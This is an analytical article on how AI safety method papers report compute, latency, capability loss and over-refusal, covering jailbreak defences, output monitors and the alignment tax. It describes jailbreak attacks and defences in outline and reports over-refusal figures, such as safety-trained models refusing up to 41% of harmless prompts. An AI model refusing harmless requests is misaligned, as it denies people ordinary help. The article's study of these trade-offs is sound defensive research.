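# Reporting compute, latency and capability costs in AI safety method papers

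## What a safety method costs and how each cost is measured

A safety method is a technique for making an AI model behave more safely, for instance by teaching a chatbot to refuse requests for help with building weapons. Researchers mostly judge these methods by how much harmful output they prevent, but the methods also have costs. A method may require another round of training, add computation to every later query, make users wait longer, make the model worse at its ordinary job, or cause it to refuse harmless requests. Frontier developers, the companies that train and serve the most capable models, have to weigh these costs against the gain in safety, and they can't do that if a paper reports only the gain.

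*RAPO* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) trained reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, to begin that chain with a paragraph on whether the request is safe. The aim was to stop jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model complies. For the 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen-3, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that obtain harmful output) fell from 62.3% to 7.4% on the WildJailbreak test.

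A developer considering the method would want to know how much compute and response time it adds and how it affects the error rate. Wei and colleagues report only the effect on errors. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look suspicious, the share that the model answered fell from 99.2% to 90.4%. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a reasoning test across many subjects, fell from 63.0% to 60.3%. They give no GPU hours, response times or count of the tokens (word fragments) that the trained model writes. The method almost certainly adds compute and response time, though, because the model writes its safety paragraph even for harmless prompts. The training reward depends on the paragraph's length: two to four sentences for a plain request, five to eight for an indirect one, and more than eight for a complex one. The judge model that assigns the reward is instructed to treat any prompt longer than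 four sentences as complex. A user who pastes in a long, harmless email may therefore have to wait for at least nine sentences of safety analysis before the model responds to the email.

### Where a method acts

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) sorts defences into six stages, from training to a final check on the output. For counting costs, it is enough to distinguish between training the model, running it to answer queries (inference), and running a separate monitor.

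With a training method, the developer pays once for building the data, running the training and testing the result. Preparing the data can add more time than the training run. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026), the extra time goes mainly into having a judge model score the training examples, and the training itself takes hardly longer than the standard version. The trained model is no bigger than before, so it costs more to run only if it writes more. Average response length crept up during training with *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a method that rewards safe reasoning. The paper presents this as evidence of more elaborate safety reasoning, but longer responses also make each query more expensive to serve. Training can also make a model too cautious. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) compared a 7-billion-parameter model with two safety-trained variants and found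 that refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 1.6% to 41.2% with one method and 36.4% with the other.

A safety method that acts at inference leaves the model's parameters unchanged but uses more compute per query. One common form, best-of-N, generates N answers and keeps the one that a scoring model rates safest, so compute grows roughly in proportion to N. *Saffron-1* (2025) compares several such methods under one fixed inference budget. This is a fair way to rank them, but it does not by itself show how far that budget exceeds the compute needed for a single unprotected answer.

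A separate monitor is a second model that reads the prompt, the answer or both, and can block them. It needs its own memory and compute. *Snare* (2026) compares twelve defences and attributes the high memory use and latency of most of them to such added classifiers and helper models. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company's internal monitor, Safety Reasoner, used as much as 16% of total compute in some launches. OpenAI limits this by using small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that Safety Reasoner should review. In some circumstances it also runs the monitor asynchronously, so that the user doesn't have to wait for the result, but this doesn't reduce compute.

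Luo and Han's strongest combination of guards cut attack success by 97.4% on average, but it added 43.1 billion parameters of guard models and lengthened the average response by 2.16 seconds. Their lightest combination cut attack success by 86.7%, with 7.1 billion extra parameters and no measurable delay.

### Units, and what they leave out

| Quantity | Meaning | Usual unit |
|---|---|---|
| Computing work | Number of floating-point operations, the elementary sums a processor performs | FLOPs |
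| Latency | Time a user waits, to the first token or for each later token | Seconds, as a median and a 95th percentile |
| Throughput | Output of given hardware over time | Tokens or requests per second |
| Memory | Space that a model and its working data occupy on the processor | Gigabytes |
| Capability delta | Change in the score on useful tasks that the method causes | Percentage points |
| Over-refusal | Declining a harmless request | Share of harmless requests |

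A paper needs to report both median and 95th-percentile latency because delays vary between queries. Half of all queries finish within the median, and 95% finish within the 95th percentile. Suppose a cascade sends one query in ten to a slow check that takes two seconds. The average delay is 0.2 seconds, the median is close to zero, and the 95th percentile is two seconds. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) defines latency as an average, which on its own would not show that one query in ten is delayed by two seconds.

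Latency figures also depend on which queries are timed. *Capability-Routed Guard* (2026) gives latency only for attacks that the defence blocked, on the grounds that successful attacks end early and would make a weak defence look fast. This is reasonable for comparing defences under attack, but the figure does not cover harmless queries, which presumably make up most of a developer's traffic.

Throughput reflects a developer's spending more closely than latency does, because developers pay for hardware by the hour. A method can do well on one measure and badly on the other, since processing many queries in one batch raises throughput but may make each user wait longer. Memory is another constraint. At two bytes per parameter, a common storage format, Luo and Han's 43.1 billion extra parameters would take up about 86 of the 96 gigabytes on the GPU they used for their timings.

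Papers report a drop in capability either in percentage points or as a percentage of the original score. With RAPO, for example, the MMLU-Pro score fell by 2.7 percentage points, or 4.3% of the original score. Measured over-refusal depends heavily on the test prompts. Luo and Han's strongest combination of guards, placed in front of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, rejected 8.0% of XSTest's harmless prompts, while the model without guards rejected none. The quality of answers to ordinary instructions fell by only 0.5%. Luo and Han attribute the rejections to extreme boundary cases, such as a question about a fictional character's credit card details. A refusal rate on XSTest can therefore warn of over-refusal, but it shouldn't be read as the share of customers who would be refused.

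### Estimating computing work

Two approximations let a reader estimate FLOPs when a paper gives only model size and token counts. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains where they come from. When a model processes a token, each parameter typically takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so this forward pass costs about 2 FLOPs per parameter. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. It costs about twice as much as the forward pass, because each layer needs one calculation for its own weights and another to pass the error back to the layer before. Two plus four makes six:

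- training work ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- inference work ≈ 2 × parameters, for each token

For example, *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training set of 1,000 safety-reasoning traces with an average length of 205 tokens. One training pass over them with an 8-billion-parameter model takes 6 × 8 billion × 205,000, or about 9.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs. An H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second, and Epoch AI suggests assuming that large language models reach 30% of the peak in training. At that rate, the pass would take about half a minute on one H100.

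Suppose the trained model writes 205 tokens of safety reasoning on every query. (This is an assumption, since the traces came from a teacher model.) The extra inference compute is 2 × 8 billion × 205, or about 3.3 × 10¹² FLOPs per query. That is very little, but after 3,000 queries the total equals the compute used in the training pass. This number of queries doesn't depend on the model's size, which cancels out. For a service with millions of users, almost all the compute for such a method would go to serving it.

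Inference overhead is the extra work a safety method adds, as a share of the work the unprotected model would do. If the model would otherwise write 500 tokens, an extra 205 are an overhead of 41%. If it would write 5,000, as a reasoning model might on a hard problem, the same 205 are an overhead of about 4%.

Both formulas are rough and leave out the computation that grows with the length of the text. In reinforcement learning, which RAPO uses, the model also has to write several answers to each prompt, and a judge has to score them before any update. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token. Microsoft Foundry's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* lists that monitor at 21 billion parameters, of which 3.6 billion are active. Compute depends on the active parameters and is about 7 billion FLOPs per token, while memory has to hold all 21 billion parameters. FLOPs also don't convert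 directly into seconds. Epoch AI points out that the speed of moving data from memory is often the bottleneck, and this is particularly relevant to a model that produces its answer one token at a time.

### The cost of the experiments and the cost of adoption

Experiment cost is the compute researchers used to produce their results. Adoption cost is the cost to a developer of using the method on its own model and traffic. A paper can report experiment cost in detail and still not give a developer enough information to estimate adoption cost.

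*Shifting the Gradient* (2026), a study of defensive training methods, reports the compute used for its experiments. Each training run used 4,681 examples and took about 15 minutes on one H100. The full set of about 450 runs took about 150 GPU-hours including evaluation, or about 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs by Epoch AI's conversion from GPU time. Preliminary experiments used additional compute. This is a good answer to a checklist question about the resources needed to reproduce the experiments, but a developer has no reason to reproduce 450 runs. A developer would apply a method to a much larger model and then serve that model for months, and the compute statement doesn't help them estimate whether the model's answers would be longer or slower.

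*AnchorRep* (2026), a jailbreak defence, reports that applying the method once takes 15 to 30 minutes on a single L40S GPU, plus about two minutes of one-time preparation. It also mentions that the search for good settings took substantially more compute, and a developer with a different model might have to repeat part of that search. The paper's compute statement gives no figure for serving overhead. The overhead may be zero if the model answers at the same length and speed as before, but the statement needed a sentence to settle this.

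### The alignment tax

Together, these costs are usually called the alignment tax, or safety tax, meaning any extra cost of an aligned system (one that does what people intend) compared with an unaligned one. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The EA Forum entry on the term lists a 2017 page by Yudkowsky about the cost in time. Alignment Forum's *Aligning adds time* gives the proposition that a careful project would need at least 50% longer than one that cut every corner, or two years longer, whichever is less. Later use is broader, and LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* warns that the word "tax" can mislead because the term covers developer time, extra compute and lost performance as well as money.

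Jan Leike, then head of the safety team at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay in circulation by January 2023. A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model that followed instructions, scores fell on some question-answering and translation tests, though mixing in some of the original training data mostly reversed the drop. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, compute and payment for human feedback. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT was 5–20% of the development cost of GPT-3, the model it was built on. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time needed to turn a raw model into one fit for release, which was about nine months for GPT-3. Leike held that all three hinder adoption, most of all in competitive markets.

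He also proposed measuring lost performance as extra compute. If the unaligned model scores Z on a task and the aligned model scores less, the aligned model is given more compute at inference, for example to write several answers and keep the best, until it also scores Z. If that takes T% more compute, the tax is T%. This turns a drop in a test score into an expense a developer can budget for, but papers like RAPO do not report the measurement needed for the conversion. A fall of 2.7 points on MMLU-Pro does not show how many extra answers would recover the points, or whether any number would, since a model that has learned to refuse a certain kind of harmless question may well refuse it on every attempt.

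Leike gives two examples of an alignment tax but calculates them inconsistently. He says a model that always has to write two answers instead of one has a 100% tax, which counts only the additional answer. For a model that has to write four answers on 10% of tasks, he calculates a tax of 4 × 10% = 40%, which counts all four answers, including the one the unaligned model would have written anyway. In general, if a share p of tasks needs n answers, total compute is 1 + p(n − 1) times what it was, and the tax is p(n − 1). That gives 100% for the first example and 10% × 3 = 30% for the second. A reader made the same correction on LessWrong, in a comment under *[Linkpost] Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes* (Orpheus16, 2023). Elsewhere in the essay, Leike correctly calculates that a 1,000% tax on alignment work worth 1% of a system's development cost brings that work to 11%, the original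 1% plus another 10%.

The error is small, but it shows how easily people can misread a percentage when its baseline is unstated. OpenAI's 16% figure could be misread the same way. It is safety reasoning's share of total compute, so safety reasoning adds about 19% to the other 84%. OpenAI also does not say exactly what the total includes, and 16% of the compute used to answer users is a different amount from 16% of all the compute used for a launch.

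## How often papers report these costs

Researchers have counted how often papers across machine learning as a whole report costs. They mostly checked whether a paper names the hardware used in its experiments, which is a much weaker requirement than stating how much compute and latency a method would add or how much it would reduce capability.

### Surveys of machine learning papers

Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, studied 6,517 papers on foundation models. The sample combines papers they found by searching the titles and abstracts of 34,828 papers accepted at eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024 with some rejected or withdrawn submissions from one conference. They used GPT-4o mini to extract details of hardware, data and funding from the PDFs. By this method, 16.5% of the papers gave the number of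 GPUs, 24.2% the type of GPU and 12.9% an inference time.

These percentages are uncertain. In another sentence, Hao and colleagues give 16.8% (1,096 papers) for GPU type and 24.7% (1,608 papers) for GPU memory. Both pairs of percentages seem to come from the same two counts. Dividing the counts by 6,640, the total before 123 duplicates were removed, gives the first pair, and dividing them by 6,517, the total afterwards, gives the second. But the labels differ between the two sentences, so the share of papers naming a GPU type could be about 17% or about 25%.

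The figure for inference time has a different problem. GPT-4o mini was instructed to retrieve a short passage that "contains GPU time", which would include a remark that training took six hours on one GPU. The 12.9% is therefore not the share of papers that measured how long a user waits for an answer.

The extraction also missed many figures that papers did report. Hao and colleagues checked it on 312 papers whose first authors had answered a survey. Two researchers found a GPU count in 172 of these papers, while GPT-4o mini found one in 116, about two-thirds as many. If it missed the same proportion across all papers, the true rate for GPU counts would be about 24%, not 16.5%. It did far worse on GPU hours, which the researchers found in 249 papers. Hao and colleagues give the extraction's miss rate as 88.6%, which would mean it found GPU hours in fewer than 40. The 12.9% figure is therefore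 probably much too low, even as the share of papers that mention any GPU time.

The software does not fully explain the low rates. The 312 papers came from authors who volunteered in response to mailing lists and social media posts and received a $20 gift card. GPT-4o mini found GPU counts in 37% of these papers, more than twice its rate for the main collection. The volunteers' papers apparently report hardware more often than most, so many papers in the main collection probably do lack the information.

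Even a stated GPU count can be wrong. Hao and colleagues compared the number of GPUs stated in 140 papers with the number each first author gave in the survey. The two matched in 54 cases. In 65, the author had used more GPUs than the paper stated, and in 21, fewer. Some respondents said they had used the extra GPUs for experiments they left out of the final paper. Others had used several hardware set-ups and described only the one used for most of the experiments.

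Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, found higher reporting rates with a more accurate method. They covered 13,921 papers from the main programmes of three language-processing conferences (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL) between 2020 and 2025. They labelled 400 papers by hand, tested several language models against those labels, and then chose one to extract the data from the full set. It scored 0.88 for correctly identifying both the GPU model and the number of GPUs, where 1 means no omissions and no false entries.

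The share of papers naming at least one identifiable GPU model rose from about 30% in 2020 to 57% in 2025, and the share giving both the model and the number of GPUs rose from about 15% to 49%. Over the whole period, 38.5% gave both, well above the 16.5% that Hao and colleagues report for GPU counts alone. Their weaker extraction probably explains a good part of the gap, though the two collections also differ in years and conferences. The right target is below 100%, because a paper that only sends questions to a commercial model has no GPU to name, and 24 of the 312 papers that Hao and colleagues checked used other hardware.

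The trend is encouraging, but it concerns only hardware capability, which Chen and colleagues calculate by multiplying the number of GPUs a paper used by the peak speed of each. They leave out GPU hours, training FLOPs, money and energy. In 2025 the median was 1,248 trillion operations per second, the combined peak speed of four A100s, a common data-centre GPU. Four A100s have the same capability whether they run for an hour or a month, although a month is about 720 times as much computing.

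Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute*, an appeal to machine learning researchers in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, applies a stricter test, which requires a paper to state its training compute unambiguously, for instance as a number of FLOPs. No paper that won an award or an honourable mention at ICLR, AAAI or NeurIPS in 2021 passed. The article does not give the number of papers checked, and award winners are not a random sample. The article also rejects hardware plus training time as a substitute for FLOPs, so the 49% of papers that gave a GPU model and number in 2025 would not pass on that information alone.

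Epoch AI acknowledges that researchers lack good tools for measuring compute. Profilers, which count operations while a model runs, sometimes overcount or undercount. Until better tools exist, Epoch AI recommends estimating FLOPs either from the model's architecture or from the hardware and training time. The first method is usually more accurate, but the second is often easier for complicated architectures. Epoch AI most wants papers to report the compute used in the final training run. Including earlier experiments and the search for good settings would be more rigorous, but it accepts that this is harder.

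Its reasons for reporting FLOPs include making results easier to reproduce, forecasting what larger models will be able to do, and giving regulators a measure on which to base rules. These purposes require knowing how large a training run was, not what a method adds to each query. Almost everything in these surveys concerns experiment costs, and a safety paper could meet the criteria in all of them without reporting any serving costs.

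### What jailbreak defence papers measured

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mainly tests eleven jailbreak defences, but it begins with a table of what earlier safety papers had evaluated. The defences in the table are Llama Guard, which uses a second model as a checker; SmoothLLM, which scrambles the prompt; Self-Defend, which examines the request for harmful intent; and ICD, which puts examples of safe behaviour into the prompt. The table marks inference cost, defined as the extra input and output tokens that a defence uses, as missing from the original papers.

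The mark for SmoothLLM is hard to justify. The method makes N copies of the user's prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and has the model answer every copy. It then takes a majority vote on whether the answers are harmful and returns an answer from the majority. This works against attacks that append a string of odd characters to a harmful request, because changing a few characters usually stops the string from working.

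Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) state in *SmoothLLM* that the method needs N times as many queries as an unprotected model, so an N of 10 adds roughly 900% to inference compute. With an N of 2, which they count as one extra query, the success rate of a leading attack falls from 52.0% to 3.1% on Llama 2 and from 98.0% to 13.9% on Vicuna, another open model. This is more useful than most cost figures because a developer can compare the gain in safety with the added compute.

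The current version of the paper, revised in June 2024, also reports running times. With one way of changing the characters, Llama 2 took 3.30 seconds per prompt with two copies and 4.36 seconds with ten. Vicuna, on a faster GPU, took 3.66 and 4.21 seconds. Using five times as many copies increased the running time by only 32% for Llama 2 and 15% for Vicuna, presumably because the GPU processed the copies in a batch. A developer who looked only at running time would badly underestimate the amount of computation.

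Robey and colleagues don't report a time for the unprotected model, so readers can only guess at the added delay. On Llama 2, each further copy adds about 0.13 seconds. If that rate holds down to a single copy, an unprotected answer would take about 3.2 seconds, and using ten copies would add about 1.2 seconds. The delay depends heavily on how a developer runs the copies. Zhang and colleagues found that SmoothLLM made responses take about six times as long in their test on Llama 3.1.

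The paper also reports lost capability. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama 2's score fell from 76.7% to 70.3% in one setting with twenty copies. Robey and colleagues then tried a variant that uses the scrambled copies only to decide whether the prompt is safe. If the vote finds no jailbreak, the model answers the original prompt. On a test of instruction following, this restored performance to the level of the unprotected model. The extra answer means that ten copies require eleven runs of the model, which the capability result alone doesn't show.

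When they discuss efficiency, though, Robey and colleagues mostly compare the defence with the attack. The attack uses about 256,000 queries to produce one harmful string, while SmoothLLM typically uses at most twenty to defend against it. They put the difference at five to six orders of magnitude, but the ratio is 12,800 with twenty copies and 128,000 with two, so four to five would be more accurate. The comparison is of little help to a developer, who would have to run the extra copies for every query, including harmless ones, while an attacker spends compute only on attacks.

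Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built the Llama Guard checker from the smallest of the three available Llama 2 models, with 7 billion parameters, partly for its "lower potential inference and deployment costs". However, the main text of their paper gives no figure for latency, throughput or overhead.

They do report that training took 500 steps on a single machine with eight A100s, with a batch size of 2 and sequences of up to 4,096 tokens. As an upper estimate, training took about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs if each GPU processed two full-length examples per step. That is roughly half an hour on the eight GPUs at 30% of peak speed. Most companies could easily afford this one-time cost.

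The compute needed to run Llama Guard is harder to work out, but its size allows a rough estimate. A model uses about 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, so a checker that reads a whole conversation uses about as much compute as a model of the same size used to process and write it. Llama Guard would therefore add around 100% to the compute of another 7-billion-parameter model and around 10% to that of a 70-billion-parameter one, plus the compute needed to read the written safety policy supplied with each conversation. These estimates don't measure the delay, which may be short even where the added compute is large, because Llama Guard can give its verdict in a single token.

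Whether Self-Defend's costs are reported depends on the version of the paper. Zhang and colleagues cite *LLMs Can Defend Themselves Against Jailbreaking in a Practical Manner* (2024), a vision paper from February that sets out the idea and supports it with manual analysis on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A full paper, *SelfDefend* (2024), followed in June and measures delay. Two versions of the defence with specially trained checkers added an average of 0.032 and 0.077 seconds across eleven kinds of harmful and ordinary input. SmoothLLM had the longest delay of the defences compared.

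SelfDefend is fast because the check runs in parallel with the main model's answer. As with OpenAI's asynchronous monitor, this reduces delay but not compute. To work out how many more GPUs to buy, a developer would need the checker's size and the number of tokens it processes as well as the delay.

Of these three marks, only the one for Llama Guard is accurate without qualification. A yes-or-no mark is too coarse for the other two papers, which report only part of the cost. *SmoothLLM* reports the increase in queries as a multiple but gives no baseline time, and *SelfDefend* reports a delay that reveals little about compute. The table also covers too few papers to show how common either omission is.

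### Over-refusal and the budgets of attacks

In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers test jailbreaks and defences, from choosing prompts to judging answers. They concluded that papers on defences do not consistently report the trade-off between safety and over-refusal. Many of these papers test general capability but do not include an over-refusal test such as XSTest. A defence could therefore score well on mathematics while refusing harmless requests, such as explaining how to stab a balloon.

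The compute needed for over-refusal tests is a poor excuse for this gap. Beyer and colleagues point out that such a test needs only one answer per prompt. The attack Robey and colleagues used takes 256,000 forward passes per prompt at its default settings. A research group with enough compute to test a defence against that attack can easily run a few hundred harmless questions as well.

Beyer and colleagues also criticise papers on attacks, most of which report a single success rate at whatever budget the researchers had. The default settings can make an attack seem to need more compute than it does if it would have done nearly as well with far fewer steps. Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing attacks at equal budgets or equal success rates. They list several recent papers that measure the budget, but in different units: queries per success, GPU time, elapsed time on the same hardware,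 dollars and FLOPs.

The same reasoning applies to defences, where it would help developers more. A success rate of 3.1% with two copies of the prompt is a different result from the same rate with twenty. But Beyer and colleagues propose controlled budgets for attacks, and for defences they ask papers to report only over-refusal alongside safety, not latency or serving compute.

They also argue from examples, citing papers that show each problem and a few that avoid it, rather than counting cases in a sample. This is enough to show that the omissions occur in well-known work. Estimating how often safety papers report these costs would require a random sample and human readers, because automated extraction missed so much in the survey by Hao and colleagues. The readers would also have to record experiment cost and adoption cost separately. Otherwise, a paper that only mentioned using eight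 A100s would count as fully reporting its costs.

### Cost figures in eight papers from 2026

Recent safety papers report very different kinds of cost figures. The table gives one figure from each of eight hand-picked papers, so it can't be used to estimate how often safety papers report costs. Most of the eight propose training methods or guards. Papers on other approaches, such as unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) or filtering training data, may report costs differently.

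| Paper | Approach | One cost figure | Kind of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RAPO* | Safety training | 2.7 points lost on MMLU-Pro | Capability |
| *Alignment-Weighted DPO* | Safety training | Training time compared with the standard version | One-time |
| *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* | Safety training | 1,000 training examples averaging 205 tokens | One-time, after a calculation |
| *Shifting the Gradient* | Defensive training | About 15 minutes per run on one H100 | One-time |
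| *AnchorRep* | Jailbreak defence | 15 to 30 minutes on one L40S | One-time |
| *SAVeR²* | Safety training | Average length of responses during training | Per query, after a calculation |
| *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* | Combination of guards | 2.16 seconds added to the average response | Per query |
| *Capability-Routed Guard* | Guard | Latency on attacks that it blocked | Per blocked attack |

The figures for training methods mostly cover work that a developer does once, while those for guards cover the wait on each query. This is understandable, because researchers notice training time when they develop a training method, and a guard visibly slows the model down. But if a training method makes answers longer, generating the extra text may take more computation in total than the training did.

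The figures are also hard to compare. Suppose a developer is choosing between AnchorRep and the strongest combination of guards in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*. The table gives AnchorRep's set-up time, which would grow with the size of the developer's model, and the delay the guards would add to every query. To compare them, the developer would also have to know how AnchorRep changes the length of answers and how many queries per second the guards can handle on a given number of GPUs.

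## The view that every paper should state its cost in a common form

One way to make cost figures comparable is to have every paper state them in the same form. Machine learning researchers began to press for this in 2019 because they worried about the energy that training used and about universities that could no longer afford to take part. These concerns had little to do with safety. The researchers' proposals mostly cover experiment costs, but several would also help a developer who wants to know the cost of adoption.

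### From one training run to the whole search

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, examined the logs of a language-processing model that Strubell had built with colleagues the year before. One training run took 120 GPU-hours, which would cost $52–175 on rented cloud hardware. They estimate that tuning the model for a new dataset takes 24 runs and would cost $1,238–4,205. The whole project took 4,789 runs over 172 days and about 240,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $103,000–350,000.

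The third figure is the closest to an adoption cost. Someone who reuses a method doesn't have to repeat the research but may need more than one run. Training depends on hyperparameters (settings that researchers choose beforehand, such as the learning rate), and values that work on one dataset may fail on another. Strubell and colleagues therefore asked anyone who proposes a model for others to retrain to report the training time and the sensitivity to hyperparameters, for instance as the variance of the results across the settings tried. A developer could use the same information for a safety method like AnchorRep. Its paper reports 15 to 30 minutes for one run, and the sensitivity would indicate how much of the search for good settings the developer would have to repeat.

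They also wanted a measure of training time that doesn't depend on hardware, such as the number of floating-point operations needed. In their own estimates, one automated search for a better translation model costs $44,055–146,848 on Google's TPU chips and $942,973–3,201,722 on GPUs, about 21 times as much. Hardware accounts for only part of the gap, because the TPU estimate uses the training speed of the search's base model, while the GPU estimate matches the speed of Transformer big, a larger model. A count of operations would have made this mismatch easy to spot.

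Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, put the cost of a research result into an equation:

Cost(R) ∝ E × D × H

In the equation, E is the cost of processing one example, D is the number of training examples and H is the number of hyperparameter experiments. In Strubell's project, one run took 120 hours (E × D) and there were 4,789 runs (H), which gives about 575,000 GPU-hours. The true total was less than half of that because many runs were shorter, and some crashed within minutes. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that runs can differ in cost and that the equation is a simplification. The equation is most useful as a reminder that the three factors multiply, so a paper that states only the cost of its final run leaves out H.

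The equation describes the cost of producing a result, so it leaves out the queries a model answers after release. For a safety method, a developer would have to add the extra work per query multiplied by the number of queries.

Schwartz and colleagues also wanted reviewers to give credit for efficiency. They sampled 60 conference papers and noted the main contribution each one claimed. They found that 90% of the papers from ACL, 80% from NeurIPS and 75% from CVPR, a computer vision conference, aimed to improve accuracy. Only 10% of the ACL papers and 20% of the CVPR papers argued for a new efficiency result. The sample is small, and a paper can report its costs without making efficiency its main claim. Still, the incentive they describe probably applies to safety research, with attack success rates in place of accuracy. If every paper had to state its cost, researchers would have a reason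 to lower it. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, gave the same reason for asking papers to state their emissions.

### Choosing the unit

Schwartz and colleagues chose FLOPs because they wanted a measure that would stay the same across laboratories and years. They rejected carbon emissions, which depend on the local electricity supply, and electricity use, which depends on the hardware. Elapsed time varies with the hardware and with whatever else the machine is doing. The number of parameters is the same everywhere, but two models of equal size can do very different amounts of work. Schwartz and colleagues admit that a FLOP count ignores memory and that two implementations of the same model can need different amounts of work. They defend it partly on the grounds that it correlates strongly with running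 time.

Henderson, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards the Systematic Reporting of the Energy and Carbon Footprints*, tested how well the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) predicts energy use and running time. They ran one image 50,000 times through each of a range of image classifiers and measured all three. Across different architectures, FLOPs accounted for only 8.3% of the variation in energy (an R² of 0.083) and 0.5% of the variation in time. Within the VGG family of models, they accounted for more than 99% of both.

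A model has the same architecture before and after safety training, so a rise in FLOPs should be a reasonable guide to the rise in energy and time. FLOPs are a poorer guide when the alternative to training is a separate classifier with a different design. Even within one language model, 200 extra tokens of answer take much longer than 200 extra tokens of prompt, for about the same number of FLOPs, because the model can process all the tokens of a prompt at once but has to write its answer one token at a time.

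Henderson and colleagues preferred to measure energy directly. In a random sample of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2019, they found that 46 named the hardware and 45 gave some running time, but only one measured energy and none gave carbon emissions. They suspected that the measurements were too much trouble, so they wrote a tool that researchers can switch on with a few lines of code. It records the energy used by the CPU, GPU and memory, counting only the experiment's share if the machine is running other jobs, and multiplies the total by a factor for overheads such as cooling.

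The tool also converts energy into carbon emissions, but a developer would learn little about a safety method from its emissions because they depend on where the experiment runs. Henderson and colleagues found that moving an experiment to a region with cleaner electricity can cut its emissions by a factor of up to 30. Energy use is more informative, but electricity is a small part of the cost of compute. For Strubell's project, it would have cost $9,870, between 3% and 10% of the price of renting the hardware.

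### Cost as a curve

A total also hides how much of a good result came from a long search. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, propose that papers report the score a reader should expect after any given number of trials. Suppose that researchers try several hyperparameter settings at random, train a model with each, and score the models on validation data, which they hold back from training in order to choose between models. Let F(v) be the share of trials that scored v or less, and G(v) the share that scored less than v. The best of n trials scores v or less only if all n of them do, which has probability F(v)ⁿ. The probability that the best score is exactly v is therefore F(v)ⁿ − G(v)ⁿ, and the expected best score is the sum over all observed scores:

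expected best score after n trials = Σ v × [F(v)ⁿ − G(v)ⁿ]

In an invented example, two safety-training methods are each tried four times. Method A scores 50, 60, 70 and 80, and method B scores 68, 70, 72 and 74. If a paper reported only the best run of each, A would look better, 80 to 74. But a developer who can do only one run should expect 65 from A and 71 from B. With two runs of A, the probabilities that the best score is 50, 60, 70 or 80 are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, so the expected best score is 71.3.

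| Number of trials | A, original formula | B, original formula | A, corrected | B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0 | 71.0 | 65.0 | 71.0 |
| 2 | 71.3 | 72.3 | 73.3 | 72.7 |
| 3 | 74.4 | 72.9 | 77.5 | 73.5 |
| 4 | 76.2 | 73.2 | 80.0 | 74.0 |

The corrected columns use a formula from Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020). *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* proved that the original formula's estimates are too low on average for more than one trial. The original formula in effect samples the observed trials with replacement, so it can pick the same trial twice. The correction averages the best score over every set of n different trials. A's four trials form six pairs, whose best scores average 73.3. In this example the correction reverses the ranking at two trials. Tang and colleagues found a similar reversal in simulations based on actual results from real networks. With 25 trials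 each, the original formula put the weaker of two text classifiers ahead for budgets of 20 to 25 trials. The correction removes the bias, but four trials are still very few to judge a method by.

Dodge and colleagues compared logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, with a neural network on judging the sentiment of film reviews. Logistic regression had the higher expected score with fewer than ten trials, and the network did better with more. However, each trial took 39 seconds for the network, on a GPU, and 1.56 seconds for logistic regression, on an ordinary processor. All 50 trials of logistic regression would take as long as two of the network, so logistic regression would keep its lead for longer if the methods were compared by time instead of by number of trials.

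Researchers who search at random can draw this curve from trials they have already run. A safety paper based on hundreds of runs of a small model could therefore include it without further runs, and a frontier developer would benefit from it because every run on a very large model is expensive. The method doesn't work for researchers who tune by hand, since each of their trials depends on the ones before, and their papers may not report the search at all. For one question-answering model whose original paper had not reported its search, Dodge and colleagues estimated that matching the published score would take 55 random trials, or 18 GPU-days.

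### Holding the quality fixed

Costs are hard to compare when the results differ in quality. MLPerf, a benchmark run by a consortium of companies and universities, deals with this by setting the quality in advance. Under the rules described in *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019), each task has a dataset and a target, such as 74.9% accuracy for an image classifier called ResNet-50, and a system's score is the time it takes to reach that target.

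The consortium rejected throughput as the measure because a system can process examples faster and still take longer to learn. Larger batches let a developer spread the work over more chips, but the model then needs more passes through the data. ResNet-50 took about 64 passes to reach its target with batches of about 4,000 images and could take more than 80 with batches of about 16,000. This raised the computation by 30%. Lower-precision arithmetic is also faster, but with some number formats the model never reaches full accuracy.

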